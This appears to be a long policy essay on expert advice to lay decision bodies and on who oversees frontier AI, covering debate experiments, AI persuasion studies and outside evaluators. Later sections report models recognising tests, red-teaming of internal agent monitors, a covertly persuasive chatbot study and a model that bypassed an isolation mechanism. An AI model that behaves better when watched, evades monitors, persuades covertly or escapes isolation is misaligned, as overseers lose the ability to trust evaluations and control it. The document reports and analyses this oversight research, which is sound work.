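American research ethics boards may invite a specialist to help with a study, but the specialist cannot vote. The decision stays with the board, but the board must first realise that it needs a specialist. A screening form like Emory University's makes it less likely that a board will fail to notice when it needs one.

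Permanent staff can follow a system through its updates, unlike a consultant who leaves after the report. But permanent staff are usually paid by the institution whose plans they assess. Östhammar avoided much of this conflict of interest by choosing its own advisers and paying them from Sweden's Nuclear Waste Fund.

On a joint technical committee, council members and the employer's engineers could test software together before either side takes a position. They might quickly settle factual questions, such as who can open a log, and leave the negotiators to argue about who should be allowed to. The arrangement works badly if only the engineers can run the tests, because the council then learns only what the engineers choose to show it.

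A shared pool suits councils that are too small to have their own advisers. TBS NRW, an advice centre linked to the German union confederation DGB, publishes a guide to using experts and notes that companies often consider outside advice unnecessary. Grasy developed a guide to AI agreements for the metalworkers' union IG Metall by advising councils and debating the ideas with them in seminars. General lessons can spread this way even though an expert must keep each company's secrets. But a union also has policies to promote, and its standard advice may not fit a particular workplace. A council could put its questions to a general AI model for almost nothing, though it would then have to judge the answers.

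Disclosure duties give workers' representatives information but no expert to explain it. Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform these representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. The article itself gives representatives neither an expert nor the power to refuse the system. The EU has postponed the start date for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Covington warns that employers who ignore the duty will face fines and court claims. The duty will add fairly little in Germany, where employers must already inform works councils during planning, and more in countries with weaker rights.

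### Where German councils learn about AI

The Weizenbaum surveys by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack give the best picture of how councils learn about AI in practice.

| Council members' answers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Management gave enough information to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Enough training opportunities | 42% | 57% |
| Council used its right to a company-funded expert | 16% | 17% |
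| Council had taken no steps to build AI expertise | 70% | 51% |

Councils learned a good deal more in a year, but in 2025 most members still did not agree that management had told them enough to understand the systems in use. To build expertise, 30% of councils had used external training, 26% outside consultants, 26% in-house training and 18% union events. More councils used outside consultants than used the right to company-funded advice, so some must have got advice another way.

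Council members thought their access to outside advice on introducing AI had become worse. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack cannot fully explain this, but suspect that councils now need advice about particular applications and find general consultancy inadequate. Members reported little change in their own expertise or in the time they had for AI.

Management has more help. In 2025, 61% of companies worked closely with specialised software firms on AI and 37% with consultancies. Software firms know their products well, but they want to sell them. The council can learn from the employees who use the tools, and 45% of councils had talked to staff about AI in connection with specific software projects.

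### Does the help change decisions?

Good evidence on this is scarce. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack asked whether councils had used experts, but did not test whether the experts made a difference. Their figures still allow a rough check. AI agreements became much more common between the surveys, while use of the right to a company-funded expert rose by only one percentage point, so wider use of that right cannot explain much of the increase in agreements. Better training might explain it, or companies may have had more AI to negotiate about.

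On average, better information and training did not give councils a more regular say in new technology. They might still have helped councils already in negotiations ask for better terms.

Infopro promised a training plan after the consultancy's report, which is consistent with the report having influenced management. But the account comes from the councils, and management may have intended to train people anyway. The French suspension rulings show that a court can give an expert time to work, but not that any company changed its plans after reading the expert's report.

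The Cambridge records are better evidence, because readers can trace the weakened-bacterium rule from the Michigan study to the city's ordinance. But the board used existing research, so the case supports access to independent findings more than paying for an expert. Eurofound blamed a lack of expertise for Austrian councils' limited use of their veto, but did not compare them with better-advised councils.

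Advice centres could help produce stronger evidence. A centre with more requests than advisers could choose by lottery which councils to help first. Researchers could then compare each employer's first draft with the signed agreement, and see whether councils with an adviser had won more changes than those still waiting.

### Two councils and one route planner

Suppose two German parcel firms, each with 200 drivers and a works council, want to buy the same route planner. The software predicts how long each route will take and alerts a dispatcher when a driver is running more than ten minutes late. Each firm needs its council's agreement because the software records how drivers perform.

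At the first firm, the supplier briefs the council for two hours. It accurately tells the council that the average prediction error over 200 test routes was zero and that the managers' dashboard shows only team averages. The council asks for training and a review after a year, gets both, and signs three weeks later.

The second council hires an expert before it starts negotiating. The employer agrees to six days' work at €1,500 a day, which comes to €9,000, or €45 per driver. The expert asks for the test results for each route and a login with administrator rights.

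The software allowed an average of three minutes too many on the 160 suburban routes and 12 minutes too few on the 40 inner-city routes. The average error was zero because each group's errors totalled 480 minutes, in opposite directions. A typical inner-city driver would set off an alert on every round. The expert also finds that an administrator can export a year of alerts by driver's name.

The council asks for 12 extra minutes on inner-city routes, a block on the export, a ban on using alerts in appraisals, and a rule that new functions stay off until both sides have reviewed them. The employer readily accepts the first three, which are small concessions, but argues about the fourth. The two sides sign after nine weeks.

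At the first firm, inner-city drivers start complaining within days of the launch. Their council can ask to renegotiate, but the agreement stays in force until a new one replaces it. If talks deadlock, the drivers keep getting the alerts. The council therefore has less bargaining power than before it signed, when it could have blocked the software by refusing.

The second council did better because its expert had access to more than the supplier's slides. With only the slides, both councils would have seen the same average. If the software had been sound, the second council would have spent €9,000 and six extra weeks on reassurance and probably got no better terms, since advice is most useful when it could change the decision. The first council could have found the timing fault for free by asking a few inner-city drivers to compare the predictions with their normal rounds. It would probably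 still have missed the export function, because drivers never see the administrator's screen.

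## How well non-experts judge what experts tell them

The second parcel firm's council could easily understand the route planner's timing fault once its expert had found it. Other advice is harder to check, and experts may contradict each other. The American judge Learned Hand observed in 1901 that jurors need an expert because they lack the expert's knowledge, yet they must then decide whether the expert is right.

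### What jurors understand

Many trials have no single correct verdict, so researchers often compare the jury's verdict with the one the judge says he or she would have given. Hans (2025) reviews this work in *Juries Judging Science*. In a classic American study, judge and jury agreed in 78% of both criminal and civil trials. Later studies found that they disagreed about as often in simple trials as in complex ones, which suggests that confused jurors do not cause most of the disagreement. However, only about 7% of federal judges majored in science or technology, so when judge and jury agree, both may have misunderstood the expert.

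The legal scholar Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials and considered 11 of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. Some of the juries' mistakes stemmed from what the lawyers did. In an asbestos case, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the disease gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that it varies between patients, and the jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest.

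Shari Diamond and colleagues examined whether jurors who cannot follow the science rely on an expert's credentials instead. They studied 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Only about 15 of the jurors' 257 questions to experts concerned credentials or experience, while a third concerned causation. Recordings of the deliberations showed that jurors discussed credentials but also tried to work out whether the experts were right. Those who understood the evidence best tended to have the most influence. This is encouraging, although asking a good question does not prove that a juror understood the answer.

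Non-experts have more trouble with statistics. If 1% of people would match a DNA sample by chance, many people conclude that a defendant who matches is 99% likely to be guilty. A works council could make the same mistake about fraud-detection software that wrongly flags only 1% of honest employees. In a company with 998 honest employees and two fraudsters, the software would flag about ten honest employees, so most of the people it flagged would be innocent.

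Opposing experts do not reliably help jurors judge expert evidence. In an experiment by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera, members of the public read a case summary in which the defence expert relied on either good or poor research. Adding an opposing expert made them more sceptical in both cases, but no better at spotting the poor research. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett found that a defence expert could neutralise fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the method's general error rates was less effective. Jurors may find a specific objection easier to use than general testimony about methods, but an objection that neutralises sound evidence makes their decision worse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* likewise concludes that opposing experts and cross-examination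 only sometimes help jurors see flaws in research.

A court can instead appoint its own expert. Jurors may then focus more on the science than they do when the parties call opposing experts, though they still focus a good deal on the expert's manner. The evidence for this is thin. There may also be nobody to correct a neutral expert's mistakes.

Hans and colleagues tested simpler aids. They showed mock jurors a one-hour filmed trial in which two experts disagreed about DNA evidence. Jurors understood the evidence better if they had a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist to guide their decision. Taking notes and asking questions made no difference, although both have often helped in other studies.

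Choosing better-educated members would also raise comprehension, but it has drawbacks. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, an earlier essay by Hans and Michael Saks, lists such special juries among the more controversial remedies. A knowledgeable juror can dominate the discussion, and knowledge does not remove bias. In one study, people who knew more about science were more biased when assessing evidence on climate change.

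### What discussion adds

The DNA experiment also tested jurors' knowledge before and after they deliberated. Those with less formal education knew less at first and gained the most, perhaps because better-informed jurors explained the evidence to them. A before-and-after test cannot show how much of the gain came from discussion, because jurors also had more time to think. Measuring that would require a comparison group that spent the same time thinking alone.

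The same problem affects claims about citizens' assemblies. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research suggesting that assemblies can reduce polarisation and produce well-reasoned recommendations. But assembly members also read briefings and hear witnesses, either of which might change their minds without any discussion. Three of the paper's authors work for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes assemblies.

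Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, separated the effect of reading a debate from the effect of discussing it. Participants answered a factual question, read a debate about it, answered again, discussed it in a small group of strangers for up to ten minutes and answered a third time. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate and was 62% after the discussion. Majority votes among people who had read the debate but not discussed it were also right about 62% of the time, or 65% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Longer discussion, such as the 40 hours that Snohomish's assembly spent together, may still help, but this experiment provides no evidence that it does.

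People can also change their opinions without learning anything. In an older experiment that Hans describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and the two groups ended up further apart. An assembly's organisers should therefore measure knowledge separately from opinion.

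### Two debaters or one adviser

AI safety researchers face a version of Learned Hand's problem, because people may have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human judge decides which answer is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers test this with questions whose answers they already know, so they can measure how often the judge is right.

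In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued before each judge, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The debaters could show the judge short, verified quotations, and the judge could question them and decide when to end the debate. In the comparison condition, a single adviser defended one of the two answers, chosen at random.

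Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser, while guessing would give 50%. Advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40% of cases. In about half of the mistakes with an adviser, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest one, evidence that an opponent would have had every reason to reveal. However, most of the 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, had competitive debating experience, so they were probably better than most people at judging an argument.

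Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but had AI models argue. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with no help. In a further test with AI judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as single advisers did. The human judges had been trained, and a selection process had cut their number from 30 to 21.

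Later experiments used real-world topics on which people already had beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on Covid-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate made them more accurate, but a single adviser did not. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and a single adviser could have been due to chance. The single adviser did the most damage when it argued against judges who had started with the right answer, only 49% of whom kept it.

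| Experiment | Who argued | Without advice | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI models | 61% (adviser group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI models | 51% (adviser group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

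The last row is the least encouraging, because a final score of 58% is not much better than tossing a coin. Carro and colleagues chose little-known scientific developments, such as research on "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of their judges began with a false general belief about the topic, and debate corrected many of these beliefs. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from and could write at most 100 words per turn.

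The difference suggests that debate works best when the debaters know something the judge does not and can prove it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied AI judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate can also fail when an argument is too complicated. In earlier experiments with physics questions, dishonest debaters sometimes made arguments so long that neither side could point to the faulty step.

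The experiments also paired debaters of similar ability, but a supplier's engineers may know far more than a union's consultant. Michael and colleagues note that people criticize courts for the same imbalance, since the side with more money can afford better advocates.

The single adviser in these experiments was wrong half the time, and most real advisers are probably better than that. The figures from Michael and colleagues imply that judges were right about 88% of the time when a human adviser defended the correct answer and 60% when the adviser defended the wrong one. If the adviser were correct nine times in ten and judges behaved the same way, they would be right about 85% of the time, as often as after a debate. But they would still be fooled in four out of ten cases where the adviser was wrong, which are the cases a veto is meant to catch. A second expert is therefore most valuable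 when a mistaken approval would do serious harm.

### When there is no correct answer

A debate can help a body estimate how likely a system is to do harm, but not decide how much risk to accept. In the earlier example, a good deployment was worth 2 and a harmful one −10, so approval made sense if the chance of harm was below about 17%. Suppose another body represents people who would suffer more and puts the harm at −40, which lowers its threshold to just under 5%. If both bodies correctly conclude that the chance of harm is 10%, the first should approve the system and the second should refuse it.

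The debate experiments cannot show whether people make such judgements well, because researchers score each judge against a known answer. Michael and colleagues say that debate might work differently on political and ethical questions, and that the right answer can depend on the judge's values and circumstances. They also warn that a debater could persuade the judge to frame the question in a way that goes against the judge's interests. In an earlier paper by Carro's team, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), AI models debated subjective questions. Researchers can measure which debater persuades the judge on such questions, but persuasion is not evidence that the judge decided well.

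A body could reduce this problem by having experts argue about how often the system fails and whom it harms, and having members then decide what they are willing to accept. The two tasks can never be completely separated, because the choice of figures can influence people's values. "One error in 1,000 calls" sounds rarer than "an error every day", though in a call centre that takes 1,000 calls a day they mean the same thing. Researchers can still check whether members understood the facts, whether their decision fits the priorities they stated beforehand, and whether it would change if the experts spoke in a different order.

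### AI systems as advisers

An AI model could give a works council or patient panel some of the help it cannot afford. It can explain a contract in plain language, compare two versions of a policy or suggest questions for the supplier. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about AI laws and policies and links each answer to the passage it is based on. They tested it with 24 people who were new to two AI bills. The participants mostly wanted to know how the bills would work in practice, such as what they covered and who would enforce them. The citations reassured them, but they rarely opened the source to check it. In a separate test, the system found on average 83% of the passages it needed, so an answer could leave out an important exception without the reader noticing.

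Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish uses of AI that strengthen people's own reasoning, such as turning a dense briefing into a podcast, from uses that replace it, such as weighing the competing arguments on members' behalf. Replacing people's reasoning is risky because people are poor at telling when an AI model is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgements. In one, a person saw the AI's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. In the other, the person and the AI judged separately, and if they disagreed, a second person decided. The second method did better in all ten datasets. Members of a lay body could copy it by writing down their own view before they read the AI's.

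An AI adviser might also persuade members of something false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change participants' views on British policy in written conversations. AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although all the debaters had prepared for about eight hours and four were world champions. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

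AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A deployer that uses an AI assistant to answer a council's questions could therefore have an advantage over an opposing human expert, even if the expert is right.

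People do not always act on advice they find convincing. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but also more sycophantic. Their decisions about donating money were the same whether they had an AI adviser, a human one or none.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in everyday life. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, which could have been due to chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. One reason for the gap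 is that the subject seldom came up, and 40% of those with the slanted chatbot never saw it mentioned.

That result is only partly reassuring for a lay body, because its members would ask the AI about the very system they have to judge. A smaller test in the same study is closer to their situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which in some cases had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. Participants who talked to that version became about 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. This is less than half the effect of the openly persuasive conversation but five times that of the eight weeks of hidden persuasion. A body that uses an AI adviser should therefore choose its own model and control the model's instructions.

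### Which practices the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for using opposing experts, but it is still only moderate, because the debate experiments mostly favour them while the results with jurors are mixed. Opposing experts are likely to help most when both can see and quote the same test results and can reply to each other. Members should wait for those replies before deciding. In a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge had decided after a single round.

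There is only weak evidence that a body makes better decisions when it can ask its own questions. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. But those debaters were already arguing about the one question that mattered. A works council may need to raise something neither expert has considered, such as how the software treats part-time staff, and the experiments did not test whether asking questions helps in that situation. The right to ask questions adds little burden and is worth keeping.

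The evidence for written answers is only indirect. Most of the debate experiments used written arguments, but none compared writing with speech. The evidence from jurors' notebooks suggests that people benefit from having the experts' material in front of them. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story. Written answers make it easier to check quotations and to hold a deployer to its claims later. Because the volume of information alone can persuade people, the body should give both sides the same word limit.

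Limited but promising evidence supports checking whether members understand what experts tell them. In one experiment, the checklist improved jurors' comprehension, but the study did not establish that it led to better verdicts. Asking members how confident they are helps less on difficult topics. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time in one of Khan and colleagues' debate conditions, but only 74% of the time in Carro and colleagues' experiment. A short factual quiz before the vote would test understanding more directly. A council considering the fraud-detection software could ask each member how many honest employees the software would flag, while the experts are still there to explain the answer.

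## Who decides on frontier AI today, and what outsiders can see

The developer of a frontier AI model makes most of the decisions that a public body might want to veto. It also holds most of the evidence about the model and chooses who may read it. People outside the company therefore have no shared text to argue from, whereas in most of the debate experiments that went well, both debaters could read the same story and quote it to the judge.

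### Five decisions and who makes them

A developer first trains a model, which can take months in a large data centre. Its staff can then use the model, often before the public knows it exists. If the developer offers the model to customers as a service, it can still switch the model off. The developer might later add tools that let a chatbot send email or run code. It might also publish the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy.

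| Decision | Who decides now | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Company management | Very little, since few of them know about it |
| Use the model inside the company | Company management | Report problems, if the company has let them in |
| Release the model | Company management; at OpenAI, a board committee can halt it | Test it first, if the company agrees; the EU can act afterwards |
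| Give the model more tools | The company, then each customer | Refuse the tools in their own workplace or hospital, if they have that right |
| Publish the weights | Company management | Nothing that would recall the copies |

Neither the United States nor the European Union generally requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, however, the European Commission can later request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that do not comply.

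A power to stop a deployment after release would come too late for published weights, because people who have downloaded them can keep using them. A veto would therefore matter most for the decision to publish weights. But publishing weights also lets outsiders examine a model without asking the developer. The nonprofit METR tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic models, all done in partnership with the company. METR assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish weights, with no company involvement.

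Outsiders learn little about how a model was trained, even after its release. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquired its training data, although the company had named broad sources such as the public internet and partner organisations.

### Company policies, boards and trustees

Many leading developers have published safety policies that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. By February 2025, METR had listed policies from companies including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each company writes its own policy and can change it.

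The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a stronger power. It can halt the release of a model, according to the Delaware attorney general's October 2025 statement on the company's restructuring. This comes closest to a binding veto over a frontier release. The committee's four members at the time were a computer scientist, a technology executive, a retired general and a lawyer, so technical specialists did not hold every vote. But all four were directors of the organisation whose models they reviewed, and none had been elected or drawn by lot to represent the public.

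Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. Trustees have included people from global health and foreign policy. They have no vote on whether Anthropic releases a particular model, so a trustee who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or, eventually, replace them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

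In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

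Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these groups examined abilities such as deception and offensive hacking. OpenAI describes this work as a supplement to the evaluations it runs under its own safety policy.

None of these evaluators can refuse a deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The first objection is hard to answer, because a bank supervisor works for an authority with legal power over the bank, while METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

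METR can still embarrass a company by publishing its findings. In May 2026, it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026).

A second disagreement shows more clearly what access can add. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was accurate but misleading, and only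 someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

The evaluators are all specialists, and Anthropic requires expertise in testing frontier models. That makes sense for running tests, but someone must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under these arrangements, the company makes that decision, with no role for lay people.

### The White House accord and government testing

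Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised internal safety controls, a team to manage them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The four practices, as *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes them, do not include a power to stop a release or a seat for a member of the public.

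The companies later agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor and not receive the first report until two years later.

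The government also tests some models itself. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a wider framework for reviewing frontier systems. That framework is voluntary too, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) criticized the administration for not publishing it. The letter says the government would get priority access to models, but not what would happen if it objected to what it found.

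Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. A legal duty to hire an auditor would still not let the auditor stop a release unless the law also gave the auditor that power.

### Evidence that outsiders may not read

In November 2026 METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help competitors speed up their own work.

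That reason is serious, because publishing a document that explains which methods make research twice as fast could speed up the race that worries its readers. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted evidence and listed the important types of evidence it could and could not discuss. This protected METR's credibility as far as possible, but readers still have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

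A computer science professor outside the company sees the same redacted text as a retired teacher, so lack of expertise doesn't cause this problem. Even the experts who read everything found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. A lay panel with full access would have had to decide while its advisers were still uncertain.

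Lay members could promise to keep secrets, as works councils' experts already do, but every extra reader could leak something. METR (2026) has six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only researchers directly involved in a project know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A panel bound by similar rules would also struggle to justify its decisions. If it refused a popular model for reasons it could not reveal, the company could publicly call the refusal ignorant, and the panel could hardly reply.

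Some evidence is secret because it would be dangerous to publish. According to The Jerusalem Post, the White House repeated in early December 2026 that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secure, posed no "immediate and widespread threat". If an AI model did find a serious weakness, publishing the details might help attackers before anyone could replace the vulnerable systems.

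A lay body may not need the details of a dangerous procedure to judge whether a model makes it too easy to plan. Suppose evaluators ask 80 people without laboratory training to plan such a procedure, 40 with a model's help and 40 without. If 12 people with the model succeed and only four without it do, a panel can discuss, without reading the procedure, whether that increase is tolerable. It would need a trusted specialist to confirm that the test was realistic and that success in it was meaningful. That specialist would need permission to see the procedure as well as expertise in biology.

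### More models than anyone can review

Cambridge's council spent seven months on one kind of laboratory. If a developer released a new or updated model every two weeks, it would release about 15 in that time.

Specialists could not easily keep up with that pace either. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven weeks and nine weeks after the report came out. If each of the developer's models needed an eight-week review, four reviews would be under way at any time. Companies can also leave evaluators too little time before a launch. In 2025 METR complained of having relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

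Lay members would add to the delay because they need explanations, but they did not create the backlog. Many releases are cheaper or slightly improved versions of a model that reviewers already know, so a body could concentrate on models that can do something new and dangerous. But the developer usually finds out first which models those are, and it has an interest in describing a release as routine.

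### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators usually want to know how a model will behave in ordinary use, but the model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. According to a summary by PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the assessment of whether it behaved as intended.

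Evaluators can miss misbehaviour if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tasks it recognises as tests, but misbehaves in 2% of all other tasks. If it recognises none of 500 tests, evaluators should see about ten cases of misbehaviour and will almost certainly see at least one. If it recognises 90% of them, only 50 tests can reveal the misbehaviour. Evaluators should then see one case on average, with a 36% chance of seeing none.

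Making tests harder for the model to recognize helps more than running more tests of the same kind. Specialists can make tests more realistic, compare them with records of real use, or read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but none of these methods is conclusive. Experts therefore face this problem as much as lay people do, and more training for a lay panel would not remove it. The panel could still ask how often the model had mentioned that it might be in a test. If the evaluators had not checked, members would know not to put much weight on a clean result.

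### Use before release

A veto over releases would not cover what a company does with a model before releasing it, and developers now rely heavily on their own models. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, mainly because Claude wrote much of it. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but there is little doubt that Claude is doing a large share of the work.

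A model can cause harm outside the company that developed it even if the company never chose to give it outside access. According to Deutscher, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that the model behind a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. A public body's review of OpenAI's products, however careful, would not have covered that mechanism.

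Some outsiders have examined how AI companies use their models internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and learn how staff used and monitored AI. METR could disclose only the non-public facts that the companies approved. It plans to repeat this periodically instead of waiting for model releases, which is a better way to track internal use.

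METR has also tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside companies for misbehaviour. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system, and later one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. The companies employ many capable engineers, so they had probably lacked a determined outsider more than technical knowledge. The outside experts could find these weaknesses only after the companies gave them access.

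Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests and does not let the state forbid the internal use. This requirement may not last, because the White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. The framework had not been enacted when AGORA collected its copy in July.

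## Proposals for a public veto over frontier AI

Campaigners, political theorists and researchers have proposed giving the public some of the power that developers now hold over frontier models. Their proposals usually include more detail about who should decide than about what those people could stop.

### What the public could stop

A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up the British group Pull the Plug in late 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group's *Let People Control AI* calls on the government to fund "binding Citizens' Assemblies on AI" and implement their decisions, but it doesn't name any decision that an assembly could block. A petition on Parliament's website, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, also asked the government to enact everything an assembly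 recommended. Even a binding British assembly could only keep a model off the British market, not stop a company from training one in California.

In March 2026 a coalition of campaign groups demanded both binding assemblies and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). These demands could conflict, because a binding assembly might reject the pause and the coalition would then have to decide which demand mattered more.

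Global proposals have mostly been advisory. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British organisation that promotes public participation in decisions about data, set out five options:

- a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly
- dialogues spread across many countries
- a consultation that uses online tools to combine people's views
- adding AI to deliberations already planned on other subjects.

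None of them would let participants stop a model. Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make such deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By September it was designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

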